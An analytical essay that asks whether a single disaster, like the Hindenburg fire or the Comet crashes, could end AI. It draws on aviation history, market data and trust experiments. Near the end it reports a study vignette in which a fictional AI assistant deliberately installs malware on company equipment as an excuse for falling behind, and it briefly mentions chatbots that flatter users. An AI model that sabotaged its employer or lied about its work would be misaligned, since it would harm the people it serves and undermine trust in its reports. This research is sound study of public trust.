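# How far the Hindenburg analogy holds for AI: do single disasters kill technologies?

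## What is the claim, and did the Hindenburg fire really end the airship?

The *Hindenburg* was a German passenger airship that caught fire while landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey, on 6 May 1937. Thirty-six people died, newsreel crews filmed the burning ship, and transatlantic airship passenger flights stopped that month. In the usual telling, the fire killed the airship as a technology, and people now use the story as a warning about artificial intelligence. A "Hindenburg moment" for AI would be a single, very public failure that destroys confidence in the whole technology and leads people to give it up.

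Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford who has worked in the field for more than thirty years, gave this warning in February 2026. That month he delivered the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), titled "This is not the AI we were promised". According to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026), he stressed that the lecture was not a critique of AI, and he called systems such as ChatGPT "quite marvellously weird".

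The comparison with the airship comes from an Oxford researcher's interview with The Guardian. *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*, Landymore's article for the technology site Futurism, quotes him as saying that the airship "was a dead technology from that point on" and that a similar moment "is a real risk for AI". He argues that AI holds great promise, but that companies under "unbearable" commercial pressure are selling it before testing it as thoroughly as one would want.

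Wooldridge has suggested that the failure might be a lethal software update for self-driving cars, an AI-driven breach of airline systems, or a bad decision by an AI that brings down a major company. In RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), he goes further and predicts that the rush to market will cause some such disaster. Landymore adds that Wooldridge worries most about chatbots that flatter their users and feed their delusions. That worry fits the Hindenburg analogy poorly, because harm that builds up over millions of private conversations has no single moment to film, whereas a fleet of cars crashing on the same morning would.

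The claim contains four separate assertions:

1. One event did the damage.
2. It did so by destroying public confidence.
3. The result was abandonment, meaning the end of the technology's use and development.
4. AI today resembles the airship of 1937 in the ways that matter.

The first three are about history, and the records of the 1930s can test them.

"The end" can also mean several things. A disaster can end a product, such as one model of aircraft, or a firm, or one use of a technology, or the technology itself, in all its uses and for all its makers. The crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner, ended one version of one aircraft, while jet travel went on to grow. Wooldridge's phrase "dead technology" is a claim about the last and largest of these endings.

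### The fire, and the wrecks before it

A rigid airship is a large aircraft held up by gas cells inside a metal frame. The *Hindenburg* was more than 800 feet long and was held up by flammable hydrogen, though its makers had wanted to use helium, which doesn't burn. As Klein recounts, Hugo Eckener, the head of the Zeppelin company, turned towards helium after a hydrogen fire killed most of the crew of the British airship R101 in 1930. But the United States had a monopoly on helium and banned its export for fear of military use, so the company re-engineered the ship for hydrogen.

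In 1936 the *Hindenburg* made ten trips to the United States without an accident. Its flight in May 1937 was its first North American crossing of the season. At 7:25 in the evening, after the mooring lines had been dropped, flames broke out near the tail, and the whole ship was on the ground in less than forty seconds. Of the 97 people aboard, 62 survived and 35 died. The disaster also killed one member of the ground crew.

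Four newsreel teams and a radio reporter, Herbert Morrison, were at the field. Morrison's cry of "Oh, the humanity!" was broadcast the next day. Live Science's *Hindenburg Crash* calls it the first massive technological disaster caught on film. But some of the horror that people now associate with 1937 came later. Airminded's *Empires of the Sky*, a historian's review of Alexander Rose's 2020 book of the same name, notes that the first newsreels ran with scripted voiceovers. Morrison's voice was combined with the footage only long afterwards.

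The Hindenburg fire was far from the first airship disaster, or the worst. The R101 had already crashed in France, killing 48 people, and according to Welford (2016) that crash ended British interest in airships for international travel. In April 1933 the *Akron*, a US Navy scout airship, went down in the sea off New Jersey, killing 73 of the 76 men aboard. It was filled with helium, so it could not burn as the Hindenburg did. Few people today know its name, though twice as many people died in it as in the Hindenburg fire.

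The *Akron* crash supports Wooldridge on the power of spectacle. Although it killed more people than the *Hindenburg* fire, nobody filmed it, and the *Hindenburg* became more famous because its fire was caught on film. But the *Akron* also weakens the idea that one event did the damage. By 1937 Britain had already given up airships, and Germany was the only serious builder left. When Eckener came to America in 1938 to ask for helium, *Time* wrote that Germany had practically all the dirigibles (steerable airships) there were.

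That builder also worked on a very small scale. A wartime magazine article, *Will she be queen of the sky?*, lists 144 ocean crossings and a little over 13,000 passengers for the older *Graf Zeppelin*, and 37 crossings and some 3,000 passengers for the *Hindenburg*. Those two ships were the world's intercontinental passenger airship fleet, so losing one was a much heavier blow than a single crash would be to an airline with dozens of aircraft.

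### Did the public lose confidence?

*85 years ago... (5-6-37)* reproduces a press report from the days after the fire in which dirigible men in Washington predicted the end of lighter-than-air transport, while their German colleagues "talked stubbornly" of larger and faster ships. The Zeppelin company had planned to put a sister ship, the LZ 130, into transatlantic service in October 1937, but it cancelled the plan.

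Pan American Airways, the leading American overseas airline, also gave up on airships after taking a serious interest in them. Miller's *Pan Am Lighter Than Air* describes a detailed memorandum for an Atlantic airship line in the company's 1928 files, and reports that its president, Juan Trippe, sat on the board of Pacific Zeppelin Transport. In 1936 Trippe crossed the Atlantic on the *Hindenburg*. Pan Am had set up a company to invest in airships, but according to the Pan Am Historical Foundation, its involvement with them ended with the fire.

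Pan Am's interest in airships is limited evidence that the fire ended them. The 1928 memorandum was written when the airline owned only short-range aeroplanes. By 1936 Trippe was flying to China in one of his own long-range flying boats and taking the airship home. The fire therefore removed a secondary option for a company that already had flying boats as its main one.

Contrary to the legend, the American public does not seem to have turned against airships after the Hindenburg disaster. Rose, as Airminded summarises his research, found that it did not, and that people were quite supportive of selling helium to Nazi Germany to make the next airship safe. Klein agrees that public opinion favoured the export. Welford, however, writes that the United States followed Britain out of airships after Lakehurst because everyone now saw the danger. Rose's account deserves more trust here because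 he went back to the press coverage from the days after the fire, while Welford gives a brief retelling on a personal blog.

The government moved in the same direction. On 25 May 1937, nineteen days after the fire, Roosevelt (1937), in *Recommendation on a Policy for Helium Export*, told Congress that selling helium abroad was "a sound national policy". An attached letter from five members of his cabinet set out the terms. Airships would first be filled in the United States, and the army and navy would work out how much helium they needed for topping up overseas, so that no foreign country could build a reserve large enough for military use. Helium leaks quickly from a working airship, so the United States could ground the fleet by cutting off the supply. The cabinet members wrote that a good neighbour had a duty to share its surplus, partly for the sake of "safeguarding the lives of passengers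 on airships". Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, was one of the five who signed the letter.

None of this proves that the public would have flown. People could approve of a gas sale without being willing to board an airship, and after May 1937 nobody had the chance to buy a ticket. Demand was already uneven before the fire. The *Hindenburg* left Frankfurt on its last voyage with 36 passengers in a ship that could take 70, though its return trip was sold out. The *Graf Zeppelin* had averaged nine passengers a trip on its South American route in 1932 and depended largely on stamp collectors, who paid for the mail it carried.

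### The helium refusal

The Zeppelin company treated the fire much like an engineering fault. Eckener resolved never to carry passengers on hydrogen again, and the company rebuilt the unfinished LZ 130 for helium. Helium lifts less than hydrogen, so the designers cut the passenger places from the *Hindenburg*'s 72 to 40, according to Airships.net's history of the ship, *LZ-130 Graf Zeppelin*. An airship also grows lighter as it burns fuel, and the crew of a hydrogen ship compensates by releasing gas. Helium was too expensive to release this way, so the engineers fitted the engine cars with condensers that collected water from the exhaust for ballast.

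ZRS the Movie's *The Zeppelin Reborn*, an enthusiasts' history, reprints much of a Popular Science article from April 1938, when the project still looked active. The LZ 130 was weeks from its first tests and was meant to fly to Lakehurst. Five hundred men were at work on a still larger ship, the LZ 131, due in late 1939. Congress had authorised the sale of 17 million cubic feet of helium, worth about $170,000 at the article's price of about a cent a cubic foot. Using helium would reduce lift by 17½ tons, so fares would have to rise to match the *Hindenburg*'s earnings.

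By then the helium supply was already in doubt. A German steamer had delivered containers for the gas to Texas in September 1937, and Washington granted an export licence on 8 February 1938. But *Export of Helium* (1938), a March cable report in the New Zealand newspaper Dominion, describes how the two sides could not frame a contract that definitely ruled out military use. That same month Germany annexed Austria. Ickes, who had signed the recommendation ten months earlier, now refused to release the helium.

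Ickes could legally block the sale alone, because a board of six had to approve it unanimously. On 11 May 1938 the White House announced that the president could not override a single member, and the Evening Star's *Helium Gas* (1938) reported that the other five did not share Ickes's view that the quantity had military importance. Accounts differ on how isolated he was. *Gas for Airships*, a dispatch from four days earlier, reports that experts from the State Department, army and navy agreed with him, while *Helium Ban* says Roosevelt ignored his highest military advisers to let Ickes have his way.

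Eckener had come to the United States to plead in person, hoping to cross the Atlantic in the new ship on 10 August, his seventieth birthday. He called the decision "the death sentence of commercial lighter-than-air craft". Ten days later he saw Roosevelt and sailed home, still hopeful in public (New Zealand Herald, *Helium for Germany*, 1938), but the helium never came.

So the LZ 130 flew on hydrogen after all, and the German air ministry allowed it to fly only without passengers. It made thirty flights between 14 September 1938 and 20 August 1939. Some were propaganda tours over territory that Germany had just taken, and others were spying missions, including a two-day flight in August 1939 to listen for British radar. Airminded quotes Hermann Göring, the commander of the German air force, as saying of the ship that "the thing is rubbish". In March 1940 he ordered both surviving Zeppelins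 and the unfinished LZ 131 scrapped.

Eckener, who knew the airship business well, declared it dead a year after the fire and blamed Washington's refusal to supply helium. But the fire was part of the cause, because without it the refusal would have been only an inconvenience. Before May 1937 the company could fly passengers using hydrogen. Afterwards it could not do so in good conscience, so the whole service depended on a foreign government that had excellent reasons to distrust Berlin. If Washington had supplied the helium, an airship would probably have been carrying passengers to New Jersey in the summer of 1938, even after the fire.

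### The fire that saved the airship

Twenty-nine years before Lakehurst, a very similar fire had the opposite effect. On 5 August 1908 the LZ 4, an early airship of Count Ferdinand von Zeppelin, came down with engine trouble in a meadow at Echterdingen, near Stuttgart, during a 24-hour test flight on which its German government funding depended. *Der Tag von Echterdingen* (Klagholz, 2008) recounts that between 40,000 and 100,000 people came to see it. In the afternoon a storm tore the ship from its mooring and drove it into apple trees, and 15,000 cubic metres of hydrogen burned in seconds. The next day the French newspaper Le Matin announced the death of Zeppelin airship travel.

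The crowd began collecting money for a new ship while still at the site. The appeal raised 6.25 million gold marks, which Klagholz puts at just under 60 million euros in today's money. Under public pressure, the government declared the failed test flight a success and paid as well. The money paid for the founding of the Zeppelin company, whose passenger line carried some 35,000 people before the First World War without an accident. According to a note on the German collections site museum-digital, the "people's donation" is partly a myth, although nearly every town did take part in the collecting.

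The same kind of accident rallied the public in 1908 but not in 1937, partly because the circumstances were different. The LZ 4 was on trial with no paying passengers aboard, so its loss looked like bad luck on the way to something great. Germans had also made the airship a national cause, in rivalry with France, and there was not yet a passenger aeroplane to turn to. Enthusiasm had already cooled by the 1920s. *The Zeppelin-Eckener Spende* reports that a second appeal in that decade raised only 2½ million of the 7 million marks needed for a new ship. But the lack of a public rally in 1937 is weak evidence of how Germans felt, because the Nazi government expressly forbade any new public collection for zeppelins, which suggests that some people still wanted to give.

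### How long would the airship have lasted without the fire?

Tom Crouch, a curator at the US National Air and Space Museum, thinks the fire changed little. He says in Smithsonian magazine's *What Really Felled the Hindenburg?* (2017) that the age of the rigid airship "had already passed, anyway".

The case for this view rests on the aeroplane. In November 1935, some months before the *Hindenburg* first flew, Pan Am's flying boat *China Clipper* made the first scheduled flight across the Pacific. According to Rare Historical Photos' *Funeral services for the 28 Germans who lost their lives*, its longest leg, 2,400 miles from San Francisco to Honolulu, was longer than a North Atlantic crossing required, and Pan Am had ordered the aircraft with the Atlantic in mind. Britain delayed that service by refusing landing rights until it had a comparable aeroplane of its own. The *Hindenburg* cruised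 at about 80 miles an hour and took two and a half days to cross, and aeroplanes would be far faster once they were allowed to fly the route.

Crouch is right about the long-term trend, but in May 1937 an airship was still the only way to buy a seat across the Atlantic by air. The American Conservative's *How Crony Capitalism Killed the Zeppelin* notes that no aeroplane carried paying passengers on that route until 1939, and that Pan Am began nonstop flights between New York and London only in 1957. The business was not obviously hopeless either. The *Hindenburg* almost broke even in its first year, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Hindenburg Disaster*, and its owners had scheduled another eighteen transatlantic flights for 1937.

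If the Hindenburg had landed safely, the LZ 130 would have joined it in October 1937, using hydrogen and carrying its full complement of passengers. In 1939 aeroplanes would have begun to take travellers in a hurry, with the LZ 131 perhaps half built. Germany's invasion of Poland on 1 September 1939, just under 28 months after the Lakehurst fire, would then have stopped civilian flights by German airships to America, however safe people thought them. Göring, who despised airships, would have had the same reasons to melt them down for aircraft metal. A revival after the war would have needed new ships, hangars and backers, and would have faced competition from the long-range aeroplanes that the war had produced. A few luxury crossings in the late 1940s are imaginable, with the sort of appeal that ocean liners kept, but more than that is hard to imagine. The fire probably shortened the passenger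 airship's service by a little over two years, and at most by perhaps a decade.

The use that ended was carrying passengers across oceans by rigid airship, and the building of rigid airships ended with it. Blimps, which have no frame, kept flying. Goodyear's blimps had carried more than 400,000 passengers without an injury by the time the US Navy took them over in the Second World War. The Zeppelin company, founded with the Echterdingen money, also still exists (Historic Wings, 2012). In the summer of 2008, a modern helium-filled Zeppelin took paying sightseers over Stuttgart for the centenary of the LZ 4's destruction (modern-airships.info, *Sightseeing flights over Stuttgart during the Zeppelinfest in Echterdingen 2008*).

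## Why did jet airliners and airlines survive their disasters?

Seventeen years after the Hindenburg fire, jet airliners went through a similar crisis. In the first four months of 1954, two Comets broke up in the air, killing everyone aboard, and at first nobody knew why. Jet travel recovered and grew, but de Havilland, the British firm that had pioneered it, lost its lead to American competitors.

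### The Comet

On 2 May 1952 the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) began the world's first jet passenger service, from London to Johannesburg. The jet, the Comet, flew much faster than other airliners and at about twice their height. In 1953 BOAC scheduled 36 hours for London to Tokyo by Comet, compared with more than 86 hours by propeller aircraft. Comets carried 30,000 passengers in their first year, and Pan Am ordered a larger version.

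A Comet crashed near Calcutta in May 1953, killing 43 people, but an Indian inquiry blamed a violent thunderstorm. On 10 January 1954, a Comet flying from Rome to London broke up near the island of Elba, killing 35. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes what followed. BOAC stopped its Comet flights, and a committee drawn from the airline, the manufacturer de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which certified British aircraft, looked for possible causes. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause. It didn't suspect the cabin, because de Havilland had already pressurised a cabin section 18,000 times. Engineers made a long list of changes, meant to cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested", and the Comet went back into service on 23 March.

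Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. BOAC grounded its fleet at once, and within days the government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

This time the government gave the investigation to the Royal Aircraft Establishment, its research centre at Farnborough. The director, Sir Arnold Hall, decided to test a whole cabin for metal fatigue. Metal can break under a load much too small to break it in a single pull if the load is applied and removed often enough. An airliner's cabin takes such a load on every flight. At cruising height, the air pressure inside the Comet was about 8¼ pounds per square inch higher than outside, and the difference disappeared after landing. Cracks start where the stress is highest and grow with repeated flights until the skin tears open.

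Hall's team put a Comet's cabin in a tank, filled both with water, and then pumped more water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of a flight. They used water because it hardly compresses, so the cabin would split without much violence, whereas one full of air would have burst like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, and after another 1,830 simulated ones, 3,060 in all, its cabin split from the corner of a window. Strain gauges then showed that the stress at the window's edge was probably over 40,000 pounds per square inch, far higher than de Havilland had suspected.

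The aircraft lost near Elba had made only 1,290 pressurised flights and the one lost near Naples 900, while the cabin tested in the tank lasted 3,060 simulated flights. The Air Registration Board's chief technical officer doubted that two aircraft would both fail so early if the average life was 3,000 flights. Farnborough's head of structures replied that the lives of nominally identical parts under high stress can differ by a factor of nine or more, whereas the lives of these three cabins differed by a factor of just over three. The tank test also left out vibration and other wear, so its 3,060 flights were perhaps equivalent to 2,500 in service.

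Recovered wreckage confirmed that metal fatigue caused the Elba crash. Investigators dropped wooden models from a kite balloon to learn how the pieces of a broken Comet would fall, and widened the search of the seabed. An Italian fishing boat then brought up a piece of the cabin roof containing two small windows for radio aerials. The metal showed fatigue at a bolt hole beside one window, and the tear had spread from that area. De Havilland and BOAC both accepted the finding. The Naples wreck lay too deep for investigators to recover much of it, and they said only that the same explanation appeared to fit.

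De Havilland tested the Comet beyond what the rules required, but one of those tests gave a misleading result. According to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case history by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the company ran its fatigue test on a cabin section it had already pressurised to twice the working pressure. That overload had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, making it more resistant to fatigue, so the test section lasted many times longer than the cabins passengers flew in. In 1956 British rules began to require a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

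The redesigned Comet had a thicker skin. BOAC ordered 19 of them in March 1955, the month after the court reported, and used them to start the first regular jet service across the Atlantic on 4 October 1958. Later that month, Pan Am began flying the route with the Boeing 707, which was larger, faster and cheaper to run, and in 1960 Pan Am added the Douglas DC-8. Two other airlines took only nine aircraft of the new Comet's basic version between them, and BOAC itself had agreed in 1956 to buy 707s.

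According to the FAA case history, the Comet's grounding gave other manufacturers an opportunity. In 1952 Popular Mechanics estimated Britain's lead in jetliners at three to five years, and the Comet was later out of airline service for four. The crashes therefore probably erased de Havilland's head start. But the American jets were better suited to the Atlantic, so the company might well have lost the market later even if no Comet had crashed.

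### What passengers do after a crash

BOAC's order shows that an airline still wanted jets after the Comet disasters, but it is poor evidence of what passengers felt. Economists have measured passengers' behaviour more directly after later crashes.

The best-studied aircraft is the DC-10, a large jet made by McDonnell Douglas. On 25 May 1979, one lost an engine while taking off from Chicago, and the crash killed 273 people. It was the worst US air disaster up to then, and regulators grounded the DC-10 for 37 days (The Air Current). Barnett and LoFaso (1983), in *After the Crash*, compared the DC-10's market share on 18 routes in the six months before and the six months after the accident, correcting for other changes on those routes. They detected no resistance to flying the DC-10. But they had no fare data, so they could not rule out that airlines had filled the seats by cutting prices.

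A second DC-10 disaster occurred at Sioux City, Iowa, in July 1989. *The Market Response to the Sioux City DC-10 Crash* (Barnett, Menighetti and Prete, 1992) examined its effect on reservations from travel agencies in five states. In the first few weeks, more than a third of the travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 chose another aircraft rather than stay at home. Within two months, DC-10 bookings were back to within 10 per cent of the expected level, apparently without the airlines lowering fares on those flights.

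*Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) examined whether passengers avoid an airline after it has a fatal accident. The study estimated each airline's expected traffic and looked for shortfalls after such accidents. It found little or no effect before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978. For 13 accidents between then and 1985, the total loss over four months was 10 to 15 per cent of one month's traffic, an estimate barely distinguishable from chance. If a crash made people distrust flying in general, other airlines should have lost traffic too, but the study found no clear loss.

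Investors were harder on McDonnell Douglas than passengers were. The company lost about a tenth of its market value in the four days after the Chicago crash, and its shares fell by another tenth when the government grounded the DC-10. The second fall may have had little to do with reputation, since a grounding can force a manufacturer to pay for inspections and redesign.

One reason for the mild response is that a crash should change people's behaviour only if it changes their estimate of the risk. By the 1980s Americans had decades of experience with airlines and knew that aircraft occasionally crashed, so they learned little from one more accident. The results are a weaker guide to new technologies, because a first disaster can reasonably change opinions much more when the record is short.

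### September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a far more severe test, although the aircraft themselves had not failed. Ito and Lee (2003), in *Assessing the Impact of the September 11 Terrorist Attacks*, used monthly figures for American domestic air travel from 1986 to November 2003. After allowing for the season, unemployment and workforce growth, they found a temporary shock of more than 30 per cent and a lasting loss of about 7.4 per cent of earlier demand, which had not faded after two years.

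Short trips lost a much larger share of their passengers than long ones. Between the year to June 2001 and the year to June 2003, passenger numbers fell by 26 per cent on trips of under 250 miles, by 17 per cent on trips of 250 to 500 miles, and by only about 1 per cent on trips of more than 2,000 miles. Ito and Lee attribute this partly to the new security checks, which made flying take longer and so made the car or train more attractive for short journeys. After the Gulf War and recession of 1991, passenger numbers fell by 10.5 per cent on the shortest trips and by much the same at all other distances.

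This is good evidence that substitutes matter, because the same event affected every route at once. But it doesn't isolate the effect of fear, because waiting at an airport is a much bigger nuisance on a one-hour flight than on a five-hour one, and introducing baggage screening itself reduced passenger numbers. Some of the lasting damage therefore came from the response to the attacks.

Most people kept flying after the September 11 attacks. IATA's *The Impact of the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks* (2006), a briefing by the airlines' trade association, concludes from studies of air travel after the attacks that the reduction was permanent, but the data end in 2003, too early to show that. The effect was also smaller worldwide. *Effects of Large-Scale Violent Events*, which covers 443 airlines, reports that only an exceptional event such as September 11 measurably affected international traffic, and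 that even then the effect on the industry as a whole was small.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that an individual model can recover when buyers still want it. Regulators grounded it after fatal crashes, as they had grounded the DC-10 forty years earlier. *Boeing jet deliveries drop 14% in October* (Catchpole, 2026) reports that Boeing delivered 32 MAX jets in October 2026 and took orders for another 150, including 140 from the leasing company Avolon. No customer cancelled an order that month.

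Boeing will miss its 2026 target of about 500 deliveries of the 737, having delivered 367 in the first nine months (EconoTimes' *Boeing Delays Stable 737 Output at 47 a Month Into 2027* (2026)). Airlines and leasing companies are still ordering the plane, but a bottleneck in wing production is holding back deliveries.

Regulators have been slower to approve the 737 MAX than airlines have been to order it. The smallest version, the MAX 7, first flew in 2018, and the FAA has only now certified it. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026), in *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest*, expect the first delivery as soon as 14 December 2026 and the first commercial flights the following spring. Southwest Airlines, which placed 84 per cent of the orders for this version, has still waited for it.

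Boeing still trails Airbus, having delivered 524 jets of all kinds in the first ten months of 2026 to Airbus's 621. An airline that distrusted Boeing could buy from another maker and keep flying jets, much as airlines had switched from de Havilland to Boeing in the 1950s.

### What helps a technology survive

A technology is clearly more likely to survive a disaster if investigators can find the cause and engineers can fix it. The maker also has to be able to get what the fix requires. De Havilland could strengthen its cabins with thicker metal, whereas the Zeppelin company knew that helium would prevent another hydrogen fire but could not get any. Finding the cause may take more than one attempt. Jet travel survived even though investigators missed the Comet's fault in their first inquiry and 21 people died after the aircraft returned to service.

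Demand for the service matters at least as much. The jet cut the journey from London to Tokyo by more than half, which gave airlines a strong reason to wait for a safe jet. They could wait because their slower propeller aircraft kept the routes open. A slower substitute can even help a new technology by keeping its customers in business during a grounding. A substitute is dangerous when it does the job as well or better, as the car did on short trips after September 2001 and as the long-range aeroplane was about to do for the airship's passengers.

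Having several makers protects a technology, but not the firm that had the accident. De Havilland's competitors learned from the Comet, took the company's customers and built the jets that filled the Atlantic routes. Airships had only one serious builder left, so the failure of that company's plans was enough to end the business.

The value of a trusted investigator is harder to establish. The Farnborough team was independent of the maker, tested its theory on a real aircraft and convinced the company whose design it faulted. The court said it hoped the new test procedures would reassure the public, but nobody measured whether they did. It is more certain that the investigators helped technically, by telling every manufacturer how to avoid the same accident.

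These conditions come from a handful of cases that are famous because of how they ended. The Hindenburg is remembered as the end of the airship, and the Comet as a setback on the way to mass jet travel. A technology that faded after an accident, before many people had heard of it, is unlikely to be among them. We can therefore use the famous cases to learn how technologies survive disasters, but not how often they do. Borenstein and Zimmerman avoided part of this problem by starting from accidents rather than outcomes, but every accident they studied happened in an industry that had already survived for decades. To estimate how often a disaster kills a technology, we would have to list technologies, including obscure ones, at the time of their first deadly public failure and track what happened to each.

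## Is AI placed more like the airship or the airliner?

AI has most of the advantages that helped jet travel survive. It has a huge number of users, several competing makers and many separate uses, whereas passenger airships had one serious builder and two ships on the ocean routes. AI is weaker than jet travel in that many products depend on the same few models, and engineers may be unable to trace a failure to a single fault they can fix.

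### Scale and demand

The *Graf Zeppelin* and the *Hindenburg* together carried about 16,000 passengers on all their flights. OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February 2026, and over 100 million of them pay for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. These are OpenAI's own figures, and using a free chatbot takes far less commitment than buying a transatlantic ticket. But even the paying users outnumber the airships' passengers by more than 6,000 to one.

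Business use is harder to measure. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share reporting that they had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function. On that measure, the share rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early autumn 2026, and from 18.1 to 27.6 per cent in health care and social assistance (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Among firms with at least 250 employees, it is 40.7 per cent (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

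Other estimates are much higher because they count different things. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. That figure appears to come from Ramp, a company that handles business spending and has data only on its own sample of firms. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives Ramp's figure as 55.9 per cent and also cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. More than a third of those respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

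A firm can use AI without depending on it. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but executives used it for only an hour and a half a week on average. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. AI has improved a great deal since the paper first appeared in February 2026, but the findings suggest that many firms could have stopped using AI at the time without losing much. Airlines had much more to gain by waiting for a safe jet.

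Investors might leave before users do. Pandey (2026), in *AI's four colliding crises*, reports that shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 13 per cent in one week in November 2026 after its chief executive was ousted. Investors also expected the AI company Anthropic to go public at a valuation about $600 billion below earlier hopes. No disaster caused either fall, but they show that investors can pull back from AI quickly. A sudden loss of funding would slow work on new models.

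Göring ended the German rigid airship with a single scrapping order. Published AI models would be harder to remove, because they are computer files and thousands of people already have copies. Those people could keep using them even if every large AI company closed.

### Many uses, many substitutes

The term "AI" covers products that have different customers and fail in different ways. A city could ban driverless taxis without affecting coding assistants. A hospital could stop using AI to read scans but still use it to write letters. A disaster could therefore end one use of AI while others continue, much as blimps kept flying after passenger airships stopped.

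People already decide whether to use AI one purpose at a time. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that in February 2026, 42 per cent of American adults used chatbots to look for information, 20 per cent to get medical advice, 13 per cent to get news and 4 per cent for companionship. That October, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that only 8 per cent were using them for information about the 2026 elections.

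How exposed each use is depends largely on its substitute:

- **Driving:** A taxi with a human driver makes the same journey about as well, so passengers can switch at once and may see no reason to return. Of these uses, driving is the most exposed.
- **Coding:** Programmers can write code themselves, but more slowly. That would keep firms going, as propeller aircraft did for the airlines, and most firms would want the faster tool back.
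- **Finding information:** An ordinary search engine is the obvious substitute, but it now contains AI too. Six in ten American adults told Pew Research Center that they read the AI summaries above search results.
- **Medical advice:** A doctor is a better substitute for people who can see one. For people who can't, the alternative may be no advice at all.

For most chatbot users, the easiest substitute is another company's chatbot. A person who distrusts ChatGPT can switch to Google's Gemini within a minute, far faster than an airline can switch from Boeing to Airbus.

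### Many products, few models

AI is less varied than its many competing products make it look. The makers of a bank's customer service assistant, a hospital's note-taking software and a programmer's coding tool may all rent the same model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A flaw in that model, or a bad update to it, could make all three products fail on the same day.

Aviation has a milder version of this problem. When US regulators grounded the DC-10 in 1979, US airlines could not fly it for weeks, but passengers could see which aircraft they were boarding and other models kept flying. Customers often do not know which AI model a product uses. If a model's maker had to withdraw it, seemingly unrelated services would stop together, and the public could easily conclude that AI in general had failed.

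Switching suppliers is easier in AI than in aviation. An airline may wait years for new aircraft, while a software firm that has prepared to switch can move to another supplier's model in days. Switching helps only if the new model doesn't have the same weakness as the old one. Rival companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so all of them probably share some weaknesses.

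### Can engineers find the fault?

The Comet investigators could point to a crack beside a window, but an AI failure may have no equivalent single fault. AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training adjusts automatically. No engineer writes the rule that later goes wrong, and a single bad answer may depend on a great many of those numbers.

AI engineers have some advantages over the team at Farnborough, which had to build a water tank and sacrifice an aircraft. They can copy the failed model and give it the same input thousands of times at little cost. They can return to an earlier version within hours, retrain the model on similar cases, block a type of request, or require a person to approve each decision. They can also simultaneously repair every copy they control.

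It is hard to know whether a repair to an AI system will hold in situations that nobody has tested. The engineers who modified the Comet after the Elba crash missed the real cause, and another Comet soon crashed. An AI company that trains away the visible symptom of a fault takes a similar risk. But many AI disasters would also have an ordinary cause, such as a broken sensor, a stolen password or a manager who gave the software too much access. Investigators could find and fix these causes in the usual way.

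### Would people blame all AI for one failure?

Psychologists use the term "spillover" for a loss of trust in a whole category after one member fails. Longoni, Cian and Kyung tested for it in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants (*Algorithmic Transference*, 2023). In one experiment, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose state-funded home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or another person was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky.

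The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a gap of 0.36 standard deviations. In most of the other experiments the gap was between 0.34 and 0.65, which is small to moderate. People who worked in technology generalised from the failure in the same way.

The gap disappeared when the researchers told participants that different contractors had built the states' algorithms and that the algorithms had little in common. It also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. Telling people that the systems differ may work less well now. Longoni and colleagues could treat the belief that government algorithms are all alike as a mistake, but two products that run on the same model are in fact similar.

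All the participants read about a failure, so the experiments compare failed algorithms with failed people and don't measure how far trust in AI falls from its normal level. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) came closer by including a harmless version of its story. Its 684 participants read about an assistant called Ezal, described as either an AI or a human. In one version, Ezal deliberately put malicious software on company equipment as an excuse for falling behind with work. In the other, Ezal installed ordinary software.

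Participants who read about the AI's sabotage rated the likelihood of AIs in general acting immorally at 3.61 out of 7, compared with 2.51 among those who read the harmless version. The published averages and standard errors imply a large difference, of about 0.8 standard deviations. The human Ezal's sabotage hardly changed the rating of humans in general, which was 4.15 after the sabotage and 4.05 after the harmless act. Even after the AI's sabotage, participants rated AIs as less likely than humans to act immorally.

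The researchers' other experiment, with 720 participants, asked about narrower groups. One chatbot's bad act lowered opinions of chatbot assistants, and one personal assistant's bad act lowered opinions of human personal assistants. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. People therefore seem to blame a whole group when they see its members as similar, and they seem to see AIs in general as more alike than humans in general. Both experiments used one invented story and asked for ratings straight afterwards, so they don't show how long the effect would last.

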